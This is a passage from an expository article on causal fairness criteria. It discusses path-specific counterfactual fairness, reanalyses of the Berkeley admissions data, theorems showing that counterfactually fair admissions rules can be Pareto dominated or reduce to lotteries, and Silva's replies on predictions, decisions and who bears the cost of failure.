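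Fawkes and Evans conclude that one should not infer fairness from independence alone, because their result in the previous section gives the fair models probability zero. The 2021 paper was more cautious than Anthis and Veitch, describing training for such independences as a way of achieving "(partial)" invariance.

Calibration can be misleading even without cancellation. Suppose the bank can infer customers' groups from their features, and gives everyone in group 0 a score of 75% and everyone in group 1 a score of 66%. The scores are calibrated because each matches the repayment rate of the people who receive it, yet they depend only on group. Faithfulness excludes this case too, but a lender could easily produce it by using group averages as scores.

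Jung and colleagues also tested the converse by training classifiers to satisfy group measures and then applying the counterfactual test. They report that this training had little effect on counterfactual fairness and infer that faithfulness may not hold in their data. Their figures show a small effect only for smiling, where one method cut the equalized-odds gap from 7.7 to 2.2 points but the share of answers that changed with sex fell only from 18.1% to 16.1%. For hair colour, the same method cut the gap from 47 to 19 points and the share from 10.3% to 4.6%. Training a classifier to satisfy a group measure can therefore make it considerably fairer to individuals, but the size of the group gap does not show how much fairer.

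### Parity among people with the same latent value

Another possible group measure is parity among people who are alike in some legitimate respect. Anthis and Veitch include this in their list as conditional demographic parity. Generali Lince and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to counterfactual fairness when the legitimate respect is a latent variable V, such as a student's ability. For every ability v and every pair of groups a and a′, the predictions must satisfy

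P(Ŷ ≤ y | V = v, A = a) = P(Ŷ ≤ y | V = v, A = a′) for every y.

The equivalence depends on computing the counterfactual by keeping the student's ability fixed, changing her group, and redrawing her features from those of equally able students in the other group. Her counterfactual predictions then have the same distribution as the actual predictions for those students, so comparing her with her counterfactual self amounts to comparing two groups of real students.

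Cancellation cannot undermine this result, because the two conditions are the same by construction. But the standard definition keeps all of a person's background variables fixed, not only ability. Generali Lince and colleagues acknowledge that even a "counterfactual" in which the student stays in her own group may give her a different prediction. Suppose that, in each group, half the students of a given ability are predicted to pass. The condition holds, yet each of these students has an even chance of the opposite prediction after a new draw, whether or not her group changes.

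Among people of equal ability, the fresh draw also makes a person's features in one group independent of their features in the other. This sets ρ, which data could not determine, to 0 by definition at each level of ability. Once ability has been inferred, an auditor can check the condition from records alone. The auditor still has to know that the inferred ability is free of A's influence, and that any other differences between equally able students are due to luck. If a teacher's prejudice held back some students from group 1 and not others, the method would treat the harm as part of the noise.

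## Permitted influences and the consequences of the constraint

Even a college that knew the true causal model would still have to decide whether counterfactual fairness is the right aim. The criterion forbids every influence of the protected attribute on a prediction, including influences that many people consider legitimate. Admissions rules that satisfy it can also produce fewer graduates and admit fewer people from the disadvantaged group than other rules.

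### Paths and resolving variables

In 1973, Berkeley's graduate programmes admitted a larger share of the 8,442 men who applied than of the 4,321 women, because women applied more often to departments with low admission rates. Suppose the history department admits 20% of its applicants and chemistry admits 60%, regardless of sex. A woman who applied to history might have applied to chemistry had she been a man, and her chance of admission would then have been 60%. Under counterfactual fairness, this difference is unfair to her, even though neither department considers sex.

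*Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) defines discrimination more narrowly, as an effect of the protected attribute along particular causal paths. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) applies the idea to individuals. A decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had their protected attribute been different along the unfair paths only. If the path through choice of department is fair, we keep the woman's application to history and ask whether that department would have treated her differently had she been a man.

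Kilbertus and colleagues label variables instead of paths. A *resolving variable* is one that A influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A predictor shows *unresolved discrimination* if a causal path from A reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. If no variable is resolving, A must not influence the prediction at all. If only the true outcome is resolving, A may influence the prediction only through that outcome, which is a causal counterpart of equalized odds. They also prove that, even after the resolving variables are chosen, the distribution of the recorded data is not always enough to determine whether the most accurate predictor shows unresolved discrimination.

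Kilbertus and colleagues call this approach sceptical, because it forbids every path that nobody has justified. Their "benevolent" alternative permits every path except those through a named proxy, such as a person's name or the language they speak at home. If a proxy P contributes 2P to a feature X, a predictor proportional to X − 2P removes the proxy's influence and keeps any other influence that A has on X.

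### Computing a path-specific counterfactual

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, give a model of college admissions in which race A affects educational opportunities E. These affect both academic preparation M and a test score T. With A = 1 for the disadvantaged group, the equations are:

- E = 1 − A + U_E
- M = E + U_M
- T = 50 + 4E + 4M + EM + 7U_T

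The committee sees only race and the test score. Suppose it accepts that race may influence admission through preparation, but objects to the path from race to education to test score, which might reflect paid coaching or cultural bias in the test. Take an applicant from group 1 with U_E = 0, U_M = 1 and U_T = 0.

1. Compute her actual values: E = 0, M = 1 and T = 54.
2. Set A to 0 and recompute her education, which gives E = 1.
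3. Leave her preparation at 1, because the arrow from education to preparation is not on the forbidden path.
4. Compute her score from the new education and the old preparation: 50 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 59.
5. Apply the committee's rule to a score of 59 and her actual race, because the direct arrow from race to the decision is not on the forbidden path either.

If every path were forbidden, her preparation would rise to 2 and her score to 64. If a committee admits applicants who score 60 or more, it rejects her at 54 and would also reject her at 59, so it treats her fairly under the path-specific definition. But it would admit her at 64, so it violates counterfactual fairness.

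Loftus and colleagues call such a quantity a nested counterfactual, because it uses different values of A in different places. Here it is T(E(0), M(E(1))). To build a predictor, they suggest extracting background variables from the features that are fair along the permitted paths. Chiappa and Gillam instead correct the features themselves, which here means replacing 54 with 59 before predicting.

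Nabi and Shpitser limit the size of the unfair effect during training. Their predictor then averages over all the features that transmit this effect, which discards the information those features contain about the individual. Chiappa and Gillam compared the methods on the Adult census data, forbidding the direct influence of sex on income and its influence through marital status. Nabi and Shpitser's method was 72% accurate, compared with 82% for an unconstrained predictor. Chiappa and Gillam's method was about 80% accurate after they began penalising any dependence of the inferred background variables on sex. With much more training under that penalty, its accuracy fell to 74%, no better than a dummy classifier.

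A path-specific definition requires more causal knowledge than the original one. The committee has to know how much of the ten-point gap between 54 and 64 came through preparation, even though it never observes preparation.

### Different verdicts on Berkeley

Judging whether Berkeley's admissions were fair depends on whether sex is allowed to influence admission through choice of department, and on whether a hidden factor affects both that choice and admission. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) gives a statistical test for each case.

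| Influence through department | Hidden common causes | What fairness requires of the data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Allowed | Equal admission rates overall | Violated |
| Permitted | None | Equal rates within each department | No significant violation |
| Permitted | Allowed | The instrumental-variable inequalities | Satisfied, but fairness is "undecidable" |

The second row is the analysis that Peter Bickel and colleagues published in 1975. They concluded that the admissions committees had shown no pattern of discrimination. The statistician William Kruskal objected that a hidden common cause, such as an applicant's state of residence, could make comparisons within departments misleading.

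Technical skill could have the same effect. Suppose that all the women who apply to an engineering department are strong candidates, but only half the men are. A department that admits 60% of strong candidates and 20% of weak ones would admit 60% of the women and 40% of the men. If it discriminated by admitting only 40% of the strong women, the two rates would be equal, and comparing them would not reveal the discrimination.

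The inequalities in the third row allow for this. Some people would apply to engineering and get in if they were women, and some would apply there and be rejected if they were men. If sex has no direct influence on the department's decisions, nobody can belong to both groups, so their shares of the population cannot add up to more than 100%. The first share comes from the women's records and the second from the men's.

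The researchers applied this test to Berkeley's six largest departments. They drew a million samples from the probability distributions that the data support, and none violated the inequalities. Models without direct discrimination therefore fit the data, but so do models with it. The test also had little chance of finding a violation. A department can violate the inequalities only if the percentage of women who apply to it plus the percentage of men who apply to it exceeds 100, which is unlikely when applicants are spread over six departments.

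None of these tests can determine whether the path through department should be permitted. Someone who thinks women freely preferred certain subjects might permit it, while someone who thinks schools steered women away from mathematics might not, even if the admissions committees were blameless.

### The salary example

Plečko and Bareinboim use an invented employer to argue that forbidding the total influence of A can also be too lenient. Gender A is 0 or 1, X is an employee's performance and Y is their salary:

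- X = −A + U_X
- Y = A + X + U_Y

An employee with A = 1, U_X = 6 and U_Y = 0 has a performance of 5 and a salary of 6. With A = 0, her performance would have been 6 and her salary still 6. The salaries therefore satisfy the equation for counterfactual fairness. But a colleague with A = 0, the same performance of 5 and U_Y = 0 earns only 5, because the employer adds one unit to the salary of everyone with A = 1. Plečko and Bareinboim object that the criterion accepts this direct discrimination, and that people with A = 0 perform better on average but earn no more.

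Silva answers that the example contains no predictor, only an existing outcome, which the criterion was not designed to diagnose. A fair prediction of salary would be U_X, which equals A + X. Silva does not consider a formula discriminatory merely because it contains A, since the fair insurer in the red car example also needed to know each driver's race.

That prediction is 6 for the employee and 5 for her colleague, so it reproduces the difference that Plečko and Bareinboim dispute. Silva argues more convincingly that designers choose which influences to remove. If designers accept the influence of gender on performance, they can use a path-specific version in which the predictor uses X but not A, and both employees get the same prediction. Kusner and colleagues called such versions desirable in 2017.

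Which prediction is fairer depends on why performance differs, and the same equations can fit different causes. If the employer gives people with A = 1 worse equipment, the extra unit makes up for output they would otherwise have produced. If the employer owes no compensation for the cause of the difference, the extra unit is hard to defend.

### Rules that every stakeholder would reject

Nilforoshan and colleagues ask what happens when a college with limited places makes its decisions satisfy a causal definition of fairness. They imagine stakeholders who value each admission at

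P(the applicant would graduate if admitted) + λ if the applicant belongs to the target group,

where the target group is one that the college wants to admit more of, and λ is zero or more. The stakeholders disagree only about λ, the importance of diversity. A rule is *strongly Pareto dominated* if the college could afford another rule that all of them prefer.

Suppose a college has 100 places for 200 applicants, 100 from each of two groups. Sixty applicants in group 0 and 40 in group 1, the target group, have high test scores. High scorers have an 80% chance of graduating and low scorers a 30% chance. The table compares a lottery with a rule that admits 48 high scorers from group 0, all 40 high scorers from group 1 and 12 low scorers from group 1.

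| | Lottery | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted from group 0 | 50 | 48 |
| Admitted from group 1 | 50 | 52 |
| Expected graduates | 55 | 74 |

Every stakeholder in the class prefers the alternative, because it produces more graduates and admits more people from group 1.

An undominated rule must admit the applicants above a cut-off set for each group. Otherwise the college could replace a weaker applicant with a stronger one from the same group, and everyone would approve. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that, for almost every population, no undominated rule satisfies counterfactual fairness or its path-specific versions. They prove the same for two definitions that require equal admission rates across groups among applicants who would have the same outcomes, such as those who would graduate if admitted.

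If there are finitely many kinds of applicant, the proportions of each kind define a population as a point in a space. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have zero volume in that space, just as the exact centre of a dartboard has zero area. For infinitely many kinds, the proof uses a generalisation of this idea called prevalence. The exceptions are rare because two groups have only two cut-offs to adjust, while a fairness definition usually imposes more than two conditions. Even if the cut-offs satisfy every condition for one population, they can fail to do so after a tiny change in that population.

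The theorem does not quantify the loss from using a fair rule. For counterfactual fairness, it covers only populations in which an applicant's value to the college as a member of one group does not determine their value as a member of the other. It therefore excludes the equation X = 60 − 10A + U, where each person's score differs by exactly ten points between the groups. Such models are rare among those that are mathematically possible, but designers often choose them because they give each person a single counterfactual record.

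### Why fairness can require a lottery

A second theorem shows that counterfactual fairness can force a college to admit everyone with the same probability. It applies when an applicant with any given score could have had any other score in the other group. Suppose the applicants with the best chance of admission are high scorers from group 1, at 90%. The argument has three steps:

1. In group 0, these applicants might have scored high or low. Fairness requires that the average of the admission chances for those two scores, weighted by how likely each score is, also be 90%.
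2. Neither chance can exceed 90%, so both must equal 90%.
3. A low scorer from group 1 might also have had either score in group 0. Her own chance must equal the average of two chances of 90%, so it is 90% too.

Everyone therefore has the same chance of admission, which is 50% if the college has places for half its applicants. If the record also included age, and race did not affect age, a fair college could admit people by age but would still have to ignore their test scores.

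Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants with the equations for education, preparation and test scores given above. A third belonged to the target group, the college had 50,000 places, and λ was 1/4, so admitting someone from the target group was worth as much as a 25-percentage-point rise in the chance of graduating. An admitted applicant with preparation of 2 has an 88% chance of graduating, compared with 12% for one with preparation of −2. The best counterfactually fair rule gives both a 50% chance of admission. It admits about 16,700 people from the target group, and another rule would admit more of them and produce more graduates. They plot the rules on a scale that runs from 22,000 to 30,000 graduates, and describe the efficiency gap as "quite stark" in some cases.

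They report that the college needs the same lottery if it forbids only the path from education to test score. This does not follow from their definition. The decision still uses the applicant's actual race, as in step 5 of the earlier calculation, so the argument equalises chances only within each race. The college could run two lotteries with different odds, one for each race, but it would still have to ignore test scores.

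The lottery also depends on a single term, EM, in the causal model's equation for the test score. With it, moving an applicant from the target group to the other group raises her score by 9 + E + M, where E and M are her actual education and preparation. The committee sees neither, so it cannot tell what she would have scored. Without the term, everyone would gain exactly eight points, and a rule with cut-offs eight points apart would be counterfactually fair. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge this exception for constant shifts, but they expect race to affect scores in more complex ways.

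Besides a constant shift, another exception is a model in which everyone would have the same rank in the other group as in their own. This model fits the simulated records of race and test scores just as well, and under it, admitting the top half of each group is fair. The college therefore cannot tell from its records whether fairness requires a lottery or allows selection by test score.

### Judging rules by their results

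In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) conclude that designers should compare the consequences of different policies directly. A college would state how much it values graduation and diversity, estimate what each admissions rule would achieve, and choose the best one. This approach also needs causal knowledge, but of a different kind. The college has to know how admission affects an applicant's chance of graduating, which it could in principle study with an experiment.

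Corbett-Davies and colleagues give a medical example that is harder for counterfactual fairness to accommodate. A clinic uses age, body mass index and race to decide whom to test for diabetes. They cite research showing that risk estimates are more precise and equitable when they take race into account, although this practice is controversial. If race affects the risk of diabetes, for instance through diet or poverty, a counterfactually fair estimate leaves out that effect and is too low for the higher-risk group. The clinic might then fail to test people in that group who have the disease.

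Judging rules by their results does not remove disagreement about values, since stakeholders still have to agree on λ. This approach can also conflict with the law. As Corbett-Davies and colleagues note, the US Supreme Court's 2023 decision in the Harvard case bars colleges from explicitly considering race, although they may consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life. A US college could not openly set a different cut-off for each race, whether for the sake of diversity or counterfactual fairness.

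### Predictions and decisions

Silva replies to such criticisms that counterfactual fairness restricts the information behind a prediction but does not specify the decision rule. A college might predict each applicant's first-year average separately, then have to allocate a limited number of places, so that one person's offer affects another's. The rule for making offers can include other aims, such as a minimum intake from a particular background. In Silva's view, anyone who expects the criterion alone to solve problems of allocation or Pareto efficiency has "seriously misunderstood it".

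Silva also warns against training a program to predict past admissions decisions. If those decisions were biased, a fair version of them is a poor goal, and nobody knows which rejected applicants would have succeeded. Predicting applicants' performance and then applying an openly stated rule separates the prediction from the decision about whom to admit.

Nilforoshan and colleagues apply the criterion to decisions, as some earlier researchers had done. Silva admits that the original paper's abstract used "prediction" and "decision" interchangeably. Distinguishing the two defends the criterion against the charge that it requires a bad admissions policy, but it doesn't make the lottery theorem irrelevant. Where the theorem applies, a fair prediction that uses only race and the test score must be the same for everyone, so it cannot help the college choose. To do better than a lottery, the college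 has to add information that the criterion excluded. Its decisions will then depend on race in a way that its predictions do not, and an applicant who was promised counterfactual fairness would probably care more about the decisions.

### Who bears the cost of failure

Silva considers a business owner who applies for a loan and faces prejudice in the community where the business will operate. The prejudice raises the real risk of default. A counterfactually fair prediction also accounts for how the business would do if its owner belonged to another group. This may help the owner get the loan, but it does not bring the business more customers.

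A bank could instead slightly lower its usual threshold for disadvantaged applicants. Silva objects that the size of the adjustment would be hard to choose and likely to cause disputes, whereas counterfactual fairness at least offers a principled way to calculate predictions. Silva also argues that a higher risk of failure doesn't mean the owner is bound to fail.

Suppose the risk of default is 10% for owners from group 0 and 20% for otherwise identical owners from group 1, and the groups are equal in size. The most accurate fair prediction is 15% for everyone. If a default costs the bank an entire £10,000 loan, the bank will charge each borrower £1,500 to cover the risk. The expected loss is £1,000 on a loan to group 0 and £2,000 on a loan to group 1, so borrowers from group 0 each pay £500 extra to cover the effects of other people's prejudice. They may move to a competitor that charges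 them £1,000. The bank would then lose an average of £500 on each remaining loan, and would have to raise its price or stop lending unless someone else covered the loss.

Besides the public and charitable help mentioned earlier, Silva suggests tax incentives for banks. Paying the bank £500 per loan would keep it in business, but an owner from group 1 would still have a 20% chance of ending up in debt. To protect the owner, the fund would also have to cover part of the debt after a default.

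The same issue arises for an admissions officer who has seen many students from a disadvantaged group fail a demanding course. To save similar applicants from wasting time and money, the officer may reject them unless they show exceptional promise. Silva replies that this reasoning assumes the student must bear the consequences of failure. The easier transfers that Silva proposes would make admitting such students less risky, but the university would have to pay for them and keep places open on other programmes.
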